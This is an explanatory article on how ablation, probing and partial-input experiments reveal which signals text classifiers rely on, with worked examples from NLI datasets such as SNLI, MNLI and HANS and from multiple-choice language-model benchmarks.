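# Ablation and probing experiments on text classifiers: how to find which input signals a classifier relies on, and how the results mislead

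## What does it mean for a text classifier to rely on a signal?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, companies to sort customer messages, and online platforms to flag abusive comments. Developers usually train a classifier on texts that people have already labelled. An algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The developers then measure its accuracy on labelled texts they kept out of training.

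High accuracy shows that a classifier's outputs usually match the labels, but not which properties of the text produce the match. A complaint classifier might respond to what the customer objects to, or only to a few words and the punctuation. A signal is any property the classifier might respond to, such as a word, word order, length, formatting, topic or tone. Ablation experiments remove or destroy a signal and record how the output changes. Probing experiments look for the signal in the classifier's internal numbers.

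### From text to probability

A modern classifier first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them. A neural network then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the previous ones, so that the vector at one word comes to depend on the words around it. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations, or its internal representation. A last step condenses them into a single score, the logit, which can take any value, and the logistic function turns the logit into a probability:

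p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and higher logits give higher probabilities. With more than two categories, the model computes one logit for each and rescales them into probabilities that add up to 1. Many of the classifiers that researchers have studied this way start from BERT, a network first trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*). Developers then train it further on the labelled task.

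The arithmetic is easiest to see in a classifier with no layers at all. Take a complaint detector with this rule:

logit = −2 + 3 × [contains "refund"] + 1 × [contains "!"]

Each bracket equals 1 if the message contains the item and 0 otherwise. The message "I want a refund!" gets a logit of 2, which gives it a 0.88 probability of being a complaint.

Much of the evidence on real classifiers comes from a different task, natural language inference (NLI). The classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. The usual training set is MNLI, a crowdsourced collection of about 393,000 such pairs. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives an example of entailment with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge".

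### Available, encoded, used

Three claims about a signal are easy to confuse. A signal is *available* if it predicts the label in the data. It is *encoded* if someone can read it from the model's internal states. It is *used* if changing it changes the model's output. Availability depends only on the dataset, so a researcher can establish it without a model. Encoding and use depend on the particular model, and each needs a different experiment.

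A signal can be available without being encoded. Suppose the word "thanks" marks messages that are not complaints, but the complaint detector's whole internal state is two numbers, which are the same for "Thanks for the refund!" and "I want a refund!". No procedure applied to those numbers could tell the messages apart. Decomposable Attention, one of the NLI models that McCoy and colleagues tested, has a similar limitation because it has no access to word order. If the judge and the actor in the premise above are swapped, the hypothesis no longer follows, but the model receives the same words as before.

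For a signal that is encoded but not used, give the detector a third internal number that records whether the message is in capitals, and give that number a weight of 0. Anyone who inspects the internal state can now read off the capitals without error, yet switching them on and off never moves the output. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, prove the general point with the same kind of construction, a representation made of two independent numbers and an output that depends on only one of them. (Their case study concerns drone video. They also separate the presence of information from its recovery by a given kind of reader, and "encoded" as defined here corresponds to recovery.)

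Trained language models behave in much the same way. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained NLI models only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help predict the labels. A probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, still recovered tense from the sentence vectors with 78 to 83% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was almost the same for models trained on an equal number of pairs of mixed tense. This shows that a model can encode information its task does not require. It does not quite show that the models ignored tense, which would require changing the tense of the input and checking whether the output changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) comes closer, in very small networks that process strings of brackets. The activations encoded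 nesting depth, but removing the directions that carried it had almost no effect on performance.

Conversely, a weak probe result does not rule out that a model uses a signal. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in image models that count objects, replacing certain middle-layer activations flipped the predicted count, although probes recovered little count information from those activations. A model can also use a signal that does not predict the label in the data at hand. If every customer began ending every message with "!", the mark would stop predicting complaints, but it would still add 1 to every logit.

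For anyone auditing a classifier, the difference between the signals available in the data and the signals the classifier uses is probably the one that matters most. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched MNLI for surface patterns that predict a label, then rewrote examples to remove each pattern and measured the change in the model's probability for that label. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of its label were about ten times as high with the pattern as without it (an odds ratio of 10), but neither BERT nor RoBERTa, a later model of similar design, depended on it. BERT did depend on three other patterns associated with contradiction that had no detectable effect on RoBERTa. Both models had learned from the same data, so no statistic of the data could have predicted this difference.

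### Reliance as the effect of an intervention

Use is a yes-or-no matter, and reliance puts a size on it. A classifier's reliance on a signal is how much its output changes when the signal changes and everything else stays fixed. Writing f(x) for the output on text x:

reliance on s at x = f(x) − f(x with s changed and all else the same)

For the complaint detector, this is simple subtraction. "I want a refund!" scores 0.88. Removing the "!" lowers the logit to 1 and the probability to 0.73, a drop of 0.15. Removing "refund" but keeping the "!" lowers the logit to −1 and the probability to 0.27, a drop of 0.61. The detector relies on both signals for this message, but far more on "refund".

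The size of the effect depends on whether it is measured in probability or in logits. If the constant in the rule is changed from −2 to +2, the full message scores 0.998, and removing "refund" lowers the probability only to 0.953, although the logit still falls by 3. A small change in probability can therefore mean either that the classifier relies weakly on the word or that the probability was so close to 0 or 1 that even a large change in the logit barely moved it. The definition also applies to one text at a time. In a neural network, the same word may raise the score of one message and lower that of another, so its average effect over many messages can be near zero even when it strongly affects individual scores.

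Measuring reliance on a signal requires changing the signal. Comparing existing messages that have it with those that don't measures something else. Suppose 80% of messages with an exclamation mark contain the word "refund", against 20% of messages without one. The detector's average probability is then 0.76 for messages with the mark and 0.24 for messages without it, a gap of 0.52. Adding or deleting the mark in any single message moves the probability by only 0.15. The rest of the gap comes from "refund", so attributing the whole gap to punctuation would overstate the detector's reliance on it. The word is a confound, which is something that varies together with the signal under study and could explain the result instead. Su and Zhang therefore define use by comparing the outputs when an experimenter *sets* the signal to one value or another. Statisticians write this with a "do" operator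 to distinguish it from observing the value.

In real text, it is hard to remove one signal and hold everything else fixed. Deleting "refund" leaves "I want a !", which is not English. That doesn't affect the toy detector, but it may affect a neural network, and much of the work in designing these experiments goes into dealing with this problem. Even a clean intervention can show that the output depends on some part of a model without identifying what that part computes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

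### Shortcuts, and why a held-out test set misses them

A shortcut is a signal that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. The word "refund" is a shortcut for detecting complaints. It works as long as few people write "Thanks for the refund!", which the detector also scores at 0.88.

Testing on new messages from the same inbox will not reveal the problem, because grateful customers are as rare there as they were in training. Two decision rules can differ in accuracy by at most the share of texts on which they disagree, and if that share is tiny in the training data, it is tiny in any test set drawn from the same source. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners.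 A simple network did very well on new pictures that kept these positions. It failed when the shapes swapped places, because it had learned position instead of shape.

McCoy and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration for text. They suspected that NLI models were following a crude rule that a premise entails any hypothesis built entirely from its words. In MNLI's training data they counted 2,158 pairs that support the rule and 261 that contradict it. If contradicting pairs were equally rare in a test set of 20,000 pairs, it would contain about 13 of them, and a model that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. They therefore built a separate test set, HANS, from 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. In every pair the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and in half of the pairs the premise does not entail it. For instance,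 "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". Separate templates test two narrower versions of the rule, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete clause within it.

The four models tested on HANS scored between 67 and 84% on MNLI's own test set. On the HANS pairs where the hypothesis follows from the premise, they were right at least 93% of the time. Where it does not follow, their accuracy was between 1 and 16%, with chance at 50%. BERT, the best of the four on MNLI, got 16%, 4% and 16% on the three groups of templates for these pairs, and 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, with about the same accuracy on both kinds of pair, and linguists reached 97%, so the sentences were not impossibly hard.

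BERT scored zero on these sentences, even though other research had found that it handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT most likely had the information, but that training on MNLI had done little to make it use that information. When they added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on HANS, while its score on MNLI hardly moved (84.4% against 84.1%). Accuracy on the ordinary test set therefore barely distinguished two models that behaved in opposite ways on these sentences.

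HANS alone does not quite measure reliance, because word overlap is complete in every pair, so the test shows what models do when overlap is high but not what they do when it changes. A model that followed the overlap rule would answer "entailment" to almost everything, but something else about short template sentences could in principle produce the same answers. Ravuru and Srivastava's rewriting experiments fill much of this gap. Removing overlap patterns while preserving the relation between the sentences lowered the probability that both BERT and RoBERTa gave to entailment. In their runs, BERT scored 52.4% overall on HANS, hardly better than answering "entailment" every time, and RoBERTa scored 74.5%. A model can evidently do much better than BERT on HANS and still rely on overlap to some degree.

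### Who decides that a signal is spurious

Whether a signal counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Suppose the company wants to route messages to its refunds desk rather than find complaints. "Refund" is now the right signal to use, and "Thanks for the refund!" should go there too. The classifier's weights and every measurement of reliance are the same for both tasks, so no experiment on the model can reveal which task the company wants it to do.

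Researchers do not agree on what makes a correlation spurious, either. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that used the statistical meaning, a correlation without causation. The most common criterion was failure to generalise to new data (44% of papers), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%), potential for harm (28%) and unlikeness to human reasoning (18%), with some papers using several. These criteria can conflict, because a signal may generalise well and still be one that nobody wants a classifier to use, as when mentions of a religious group predict which comments people have marked as toxic.

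Confusingly, many machine-learning papers use "confounder" as another word for a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends keeping "confounder" for its causal meaning, a common cause of two things that makes them correlate. The distinction is worth keeping in looser usage too, because a shortcut is a flaw in what the classifier has learned, while a confound can lead the experimenter to the wrong conclusion.

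### Faithful and plausible explanations

Many tools present their findings as an explanation of a single prediction, often by colouring words according to their supposed importance. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. For "I want a refund!", colouring "want a refund" is plausible but not faithful, because the complaint detector gives "want" no weight. Colouring "refund" strongly and "!" faintly is faithful, even if a reader finds it odd that punctuation matters.

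Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinion of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people do their job without being faithful. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. Correct labels cannot measure faithfulness either, because a faithful explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

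The danger is greatest when the explanation itself influences a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of what produced it. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so some input will always expose a mismatch. They therefore prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular task or kind of text, rather than require perfection. A common test is to delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes.

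## What does a classifier trained on part of the input show?

The coarsest kind of ablation removes a whole part of every example, usually the premise in NLI. A classifier trained only on the hypotheses has no premises to compare them with, so it should do no better than guessing. If it does better, the hypotheses must carry information about the labels. Researchers call a classifier trained on part of the input a partial-input baseline or, in NLI, a hypothesis-only baseline.

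The experimenter chooses which part of the input to keep, deletes the rest from every training and test example, trains a new classifier on what remains, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test examples. That accuracy is usually compared with the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. With three equally common labels, the baseline is 33.3%.

### Hypothesis-only results

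Much of this work concerns SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which has about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers read each premise, a photo caption, and wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using counts of words and pairs of adjacent words. It got 67.0% of SNLI's test labels right, while always guessing the most common label would get 34.3%. On MNLI, which has the same design but more varied premises, it scored 53.9% on genres that were in the training data and 52.3% on genres that were not, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

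In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten NLI datasets. The table gives its test accuracy, except for MNLI, where the figures come from the development set.

| Dataset | Origin of the pairs | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers wrote the hypotheses | 69.0% | 34.3% |
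| MNLI | workers wrote the hypotheses | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | converted from another dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | workers labelled ready-made pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | workers labelled ready-made pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | converted from another dataset | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| ADD-1 | workers labelled ready-made pairs | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | workers labelled ready-made pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
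| DPR | converted from another dataset | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MPE | workers labelled ready-made pairs | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The network beat the majority-class baseline on six of the ten datasets. Its largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets where workers had written the hypotheses. Its accuracy was about twice the baseline's on SNLI and 1.6 times on MNLI, compared with 1.3 times on SPR. On SPR it even beat the best published result for models that read both sentences, which was 80.6%.

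These scores come from different kinds of signals. Many SPR hypotheses state that a participant in an event was sentient or was aware of the event. "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false under almost any premise, so the network could rely on general knowledge. In FN+, a program created many of the false hypotheses by swapping one word for another, which often broke the grammar. Poliak and colleagues read samples of the network's correct answers and found that 44 of 50 entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 10 of 50 that were not entailed.

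### How the labels got into the hypotheses

In SNLI, single words give away many of the labels. Poliak and colleagues measured this with a simple ratio:

p(label | word) = (hypotheses with the word and the label) / (hypotheses with the word)

"Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. "Tall" and "because" were associated with neutral pairs, and "instrument" with entailment.

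The likely cause is that workers who had to write three sentences for every caption fell into habits. The captions mostly describe people doing things, so an easy way to contradict one is to say that the person is asleep or that nobody is there. To write a true sentence, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write a sentence that might be true, they added a detail the caption left open, such as a purpose or an adjective. These additions made neutral hypotheses longer, with a median of nine words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer.

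The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Gururangan and colleagues point out that workers saw the sample premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with the model answers "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". In the finished dataset, "animal", "outdoors" and clauses of purpose, such as "to catch a stick", are all clues to the label. Patterns that come from how people produced the data are called annotation artifacts. Each one covers few examples. None of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in SNLI appears in more than 3.2% of contradictions, so the classifier's 67% accuracy must come from many such clues.

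Hypotheses written by language models contain stronger clues to the label than those written by people. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and trained BERT on the resulting hypotheses. BERT's accuracy without the premises was between 86 and 96%, compared with 72% on the human-written hypotheses. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, and 92% of the hypotheses with "swimming" were contradictions. A word-counting classifier limited to ten chosen words scored above 60% on each of the three machine-written datasets, but barely beat the majority-class baseline on SNLI.

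### Whether models that see both sentences use the same clues

All these results show that the signals are available, but not that a model trained on whole pairs uses them, because the experiments don't include such a model. The hypothesis-only score on SNLI is the same whether a full-input model uses the premise or ignores it.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models trained on whole pairs also rely on artifacts in the hypothesis. They called a test pair Easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and Hard if it didn't. On SNLI, three such models scored 92 to 93% on the Easy pairs and 69 to 73% on the Hard ones, and the researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The drop is consistent with that, but Easy pairs may also be easier for a model that reads both sentences. For example, the hypothesis that someone is asleep contradicts almost any premise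 that describes them doing something. A model that merely reproduced the hypothesis-only classifier's answers would have got every Hard pair wrong, so scores of around 70% mean that these models were getting a good deal of information from the premise.

A more direct test is to change the premise, leave the hypothesis alone and see whether the model's answer changes. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) did this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They trained one RoBERTa model on whole SNLI pairs, which reached 91% accuracy, and another on hypotheses alone, which reached 70%. From the test set they took pairs that either the hypothesis-only model or a word-counting model had classified correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts. They then rewrote each premise by hand so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the hypothesis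 is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walks the ox through a green field, contradicts this, so they replaced it with one that entails it, in which the ox carries her across the Sahara.

Each of the six possible label changes had 50 rewritten pairs. The full-input model predicted the new label for 76 to 90% of the pairs in five of the six groups, but for only 42% of the pairs whose label changed from neutral to entailment. A word-counting model given both sentences got 16% of the rewritten pairs right, so the edits had not simply added new give-away words. In a related task, where a third sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, the full-input model got about 75% of another 300 edited examples right.

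This shows that the model used the premise. It may also have used the clues in the hypothesis, because a model can combine the two. Its average accuracy on the rewritten SNLI pairs was 73%, well below its usual 91%. Some of the extra errors may have occurred because a clue in the hypothesis outweighed the new premise, and others simply because the pairs were hard.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated this kind of test. A tempting shortcut would be to give a full-input model the hypothesis with no premise at all, but the model never saw such inputs in training, so its answer could reflect the strangeness of the input. Their counterfactual attentiveness test swaps in a real premise from another example instead:

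1. Run the full-input model on the dataset and keep the pairs that it labels entailment or contradiction.
2. Replace each premise with one drawn at random from the same dataset, five times over.
3. Count how often the answer changes. This percentage is the model's attentiveness to the premise.

Two random sentences are normally unrelated, so the right answer after the swap is "neutral". To check this, the authors labelled 50 swapped pairs from each dataset. All 50 pairs were neutral in MNLI, as were all 50 in RTE, an older and much smaller NLI dataset. The authors left SNLI out because only 70% of its pairs were neutral. Its captions often describe similar people in similar scenes, and by SNLI's conventions two mentions of a man usually refer to the same man.

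Attentiveness depended mostly on the dataset. Models fine-tuned on RTE scored between 97 and 100%. On MNLI, twelve models scored between 47 and 82%, meaning that between 18 and 53% of their "entailment" and "contradiction" answers stayed the same when an unrelated sentence replaced the premise. This is hard to explain unless the models relied mostly on the hypothesis. In reading comprehension, partial-input baselines beat the majority class by 32 to 71 points, yet full-input models changed their answers more than 95% of the time. A strong partial-input baseline is therefore a poor guide to what a full-input model does. Where the baseline was within 10 points of the majority class, nearly all models were attentive.

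Ordinary accuracy also did not reliably indicate attentiveness. When GPT-3 did the MNLI task from instructions alone, its attentiveness was 93%. With three worked examples of each label in the prompt, its accuracy rose but its attentiveness fell to 62%.

Elazar and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the test. A model that follows the word-overlap rule from the previous section would pass, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. Their remedy was to add swapped pairs labelled "neutral" to the training data. For one model, T5-large, this raised attentiveness from 71.5 to 99.7% and left accuracy at 89.3%. But the model may only have learned to recognise unrelated sentences, and could still rely on "nobody" and "sleeping" when the sentences are about the same thing.

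### When the baseline finds nothing

Researchers have also drawn the opposite conclusion, that a dataset must be sound if a partial-input baseline fails on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset to show why this is wrong. They copied every SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label:

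| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Animals are outdoors | entailment |
| Neutral | Animals are outdoors | neutral |
| Contradiction | Animals are outdoors | contradiction |

A hypothesis-only classifier gets the same input three times, each time with a different label, so it can't beat the chance accuracy of one in three. A model that sees both sentences can reach 100% by copying the premise as its answer, without learning anything about inference.

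A premise-only baseline would expose this trick immediately, so they built a second version that hides the label from both. It adds one code word to the premise (A, C or E) and another to the hypothesis (B, D or F), and the combination determines the label:

| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

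Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone helps predict the label. If the dataset contains only these nine combinations, both one-sided baselines can do no better than chance, while a model that sees both words can label every example correctly by memorising the table.

Real datasets contain milder versions of the same thing. Feng and colleagues gave a BERT classifier the SNLI hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% with the full premise. With one extra word, the classifier thus solved 15% of the pairs the hypothesis-only model had missed. In one of these pairs, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the extra word is "camera". In the most similar training examples, children in front of cameras are smiling, and the label is contradiction. Feng and colleagues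 count this as an artifact because the word looks useless to a human reader. That is debatable, since a person who had to guess might also reason that children smile for photographs, but that guess wouldn't count as inference from the premise.

A baseline can also fail because the classifier is too weak. In DPR, one of the ten datasets in the table above, the hypothesis repeats the premise with a noun in place of a pronoun. One hypothesis is "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves". A person can often tell from the hypothesis alone that the noun is wrong, but the 2018 network scored exactly at chance.

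### Is every telltale word an artifact?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that "amazing" in a film review has the same status as "nobody" in a hypothesis, which looks like an obvious artifact. "Amazing" predicts a positive label because of what it means, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader works out the sentiment from the whole text. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, such as the presence of a word, carries any information about the label. With two labels, p(label | word) must be 0.5 for every word. Any correlation between a word and a label in a dataset for such a task is therefore an artifact.

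They then model how artifacts arise. Suppose that half of all possible texts with "amazing" are positive and half negative, but that the people who collect the data discard a share r of the negative ones. Among the texts that remain,

p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

If they discard half, the result is 0.67. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring the figure back to 0.5. It only makes the skew easier to detect, as the usual test statistic shows:

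z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of a label among n occurrences of the word, and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 in SNLI. If 40% of the hypotheses with some word have the same label, z is 1.4 for 100 occurrences and 14 for 10,000. With a correction for testing SNLI's 28,000 different words, the threshold for z is about 5. Very common words with a slight skew, such as "for" and "to", therefore also count as artifacts.

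Such words also had some effect on a trained model. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI and compared the 50 most skewed words for each label with the 50 least skewed. The probability the model gave the label was 8 to 15 points higher for the most skewed words. They warn that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

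Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition groups together correlations that behave differently. Suppose that reviewers like pizza, so that in "the pizza was amazing" both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. It is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult, so a classifier that relies on "pizza" is much more likely to fail on new data than one that relies on "amazing".

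Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect the correct label without correlating with it. A dataset could contain equal numbers of four reviews: "is delicious", "isn't delicious", "is disappointing" and "isn't disappointing". The first and last are positive. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, so Gardner and colleagues' test would find no correlation, yet changing any one word flips the correct label. Real data is almost never this balanced, so nearly every word will correlate with some label. Deciding which correlations are a problem takes knowledge of the task.

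Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, similarly distinguish irrelevant features from necessary ones. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so a good model should ignore it. The word "not" is necessary in "The differential will not grow", because if someone blanks it out, nobody can tell whether the sentence contradicts the premise. Even a perfect model has to rely on "not", but it is a mistake for a model to rely on that word alone.

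Testing for that fault is awkward, because the experimenter needs examples that have the feature but a different label, and these usually differ in other ways too. Joshi and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in HANS, the word-overlap test described in the previous section. On pairs with high overlap but no entailment, RoBERTa-large scored 56% in HANS and 94% in MNLI itself. BERT scored 13% and 83%. The HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives, so part of the failure may come from those constructions rather than from overlap. (Overlap in the MNLI pairs was also not always complete.)

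The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is a useful signal for sorting reviews, but they object that a dataset full of such words can't test whether a model understands language. For someone auditing a working sentiment classifier, their test lists the available signals, most of them harmless, but gives little evidence of which ones the classifier uses.

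### Partial-input tests on current benchmarks

Since 2025, researchers have applied the method widely to benchmarks for language models. Many of these are multiple-choice, and the usual ablation removes the question and keeps the answer options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the options alone. It picked the right answer 83% of the time on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options, and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. MMLU-Pro extends an older test, MMLU, with extra wrong answers that a language model wrote. Accuracy on MMLU, which has four options, was 39%, so the extra options seem to have made the right answer easier to spot.

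Training is essential because prompting alone can miss clues in the options. When Chandak and colleagues only prompted the same model with the MMLU-Pro options, it scored 23%. GoldenSwag is a version of an older benchmark, HellaSwag, filtered to reduce such problems. Prompting without the question finds fewer of them in GoldenSwag, but after fine-tuning, the options alone gave 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

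*SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures and reports a test in which two language models were prompted with the hypotheses alone. Their F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) were 21 to 29%. Since random guessing would give 33.3%, the paper concludes that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. But the models were only prompted, so they had no chance to learn the dataset's patterns. Their low scores could also come from answering "neutral" when the premise is missing, which is a sensible response. A model that always did this would get an F1 of about 17%, averaged over three equally common labels, even if the hypotheses were full of words that give away the label.

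A language model trained on part of the input can use what it already knew as well as patterns it learned from the training questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate these two by testing the same model before and after training. Their benchmarks ask questions about images or video, but the model sees only the text. They split the test questions into five parts, train on four and score the fifth, and repeat this until every question has a score from a model that didn't train on it. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7. The model could learn, for example, that more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, the score barely changed (34.2 before, 33.6 after), although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without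 the images. Success on MMMU without the images therefore seems to come mostly from what models already know.

A capable model may also work out what the missing part was. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve language models only the answer options from three benchmarks. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The authors read samples of the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. Some of it was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the question. On ARC, when a model guessed the question and then chose the right option, its guess matched the original 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Balepur and colleagues treat the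 reasoning as soft evidence, because it may not reflect what produced the answer and the models may have seen some of the questions in training. Still, it suggests that a high partial-input score does not always indicate a defect in the benchmark.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, includes a similar check. It prompts a model to choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the question. A second prompt asks whether someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the real one. If the clue is shallow, changing an option can remove it. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the answer without the question by choosing the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and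 colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

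## How is reliance measured by deleting words?

A researcher can delete words from the texts given to an already trained classifier and record how its output changes, rather than train a new classifier on the reduced texts.

### One word at a time

The simplest procedure is called leave-one-out. The researcher runs the classifier on the full text, deletes one word, runs it again and subtracts:

score of w = f(x) − f(x without w)

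The experimenter then restores the word and deletes the next one, so a text of n words takes n + 1 runs. For the complaint detector and "I want a refund!", the scores are the drops calculated in the first section: 0.61 for "refund", 0.15 for "!", and 0 for the other words. A negative score would mean that the word lowered the output.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, brought this approach to neural text models. Their score looks at the correct label, whether or not the model chose it, and measures the change relative to the starting point:

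S = −log P(correct label)

importance of w = (S without w − S) / S

S is 0 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. (The printed formula has the two terms of the subtraction the other way round, but the published scores only make sense with this sign.)

Dividing by S greatly increases a word's importance score when the model is confident. In "I want a refund!", the word "refund" has an importance of 9.3. If the constant in the detector's rule were +2 instead of −2, deleting "refund" would barely lower the probability, but the word's importance would rise to about 19.

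Li, Monroe and Jurafsky trained three networks to sort sentences from film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive. In the most accurate network, "masterpiece" had an average importance of 104 and "dreadful" had 44. In the least accurate, the highest-scoring word was "pathetic", at 8.3. They concluded that the better networks focus more sharply on sentiment words. That may be right, but a more confident network starts with a smaller S, so the same change in its logits produces a higher score.

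Negative scores were useful for finding the network's mistakes. One positive review advises readers to "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". Deleting "skip" reduced S by 83%, so the network evidently treated the word as criticism. It made a similar mistake with "bonehead" in a sentence that praises "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

### Several words at once

The same subtraction works for a group of words. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky looked for the smallest group whose deletion changes the predicted label. Trying every group is impossible for all but the shortest texts. Their hotel reviews averaged 120 words, which can form about 10^36 groups. They therefore trained a second network to choose the deletions and rewarded it more for changing the label with fewer words deleted.

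Other researchers start from a group that some explanation method has picked out, and test how much it matters. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for this. With r for the chosen words and f for the probability of the class that the model predicts on the full text:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r only)

High comprehensiveness means that the output depended on the chosen words. Despite its name, sufficiency is near 0 when the chosen words are enough to produce the output by themselves. In "I want a refund!", "refund" has a comprehensiveness of 0.61. The full sentence scores 0.88 and "refund" alone scores 0.73, so the word's sufficiency is 0.88 − 0.73 = 0.15.

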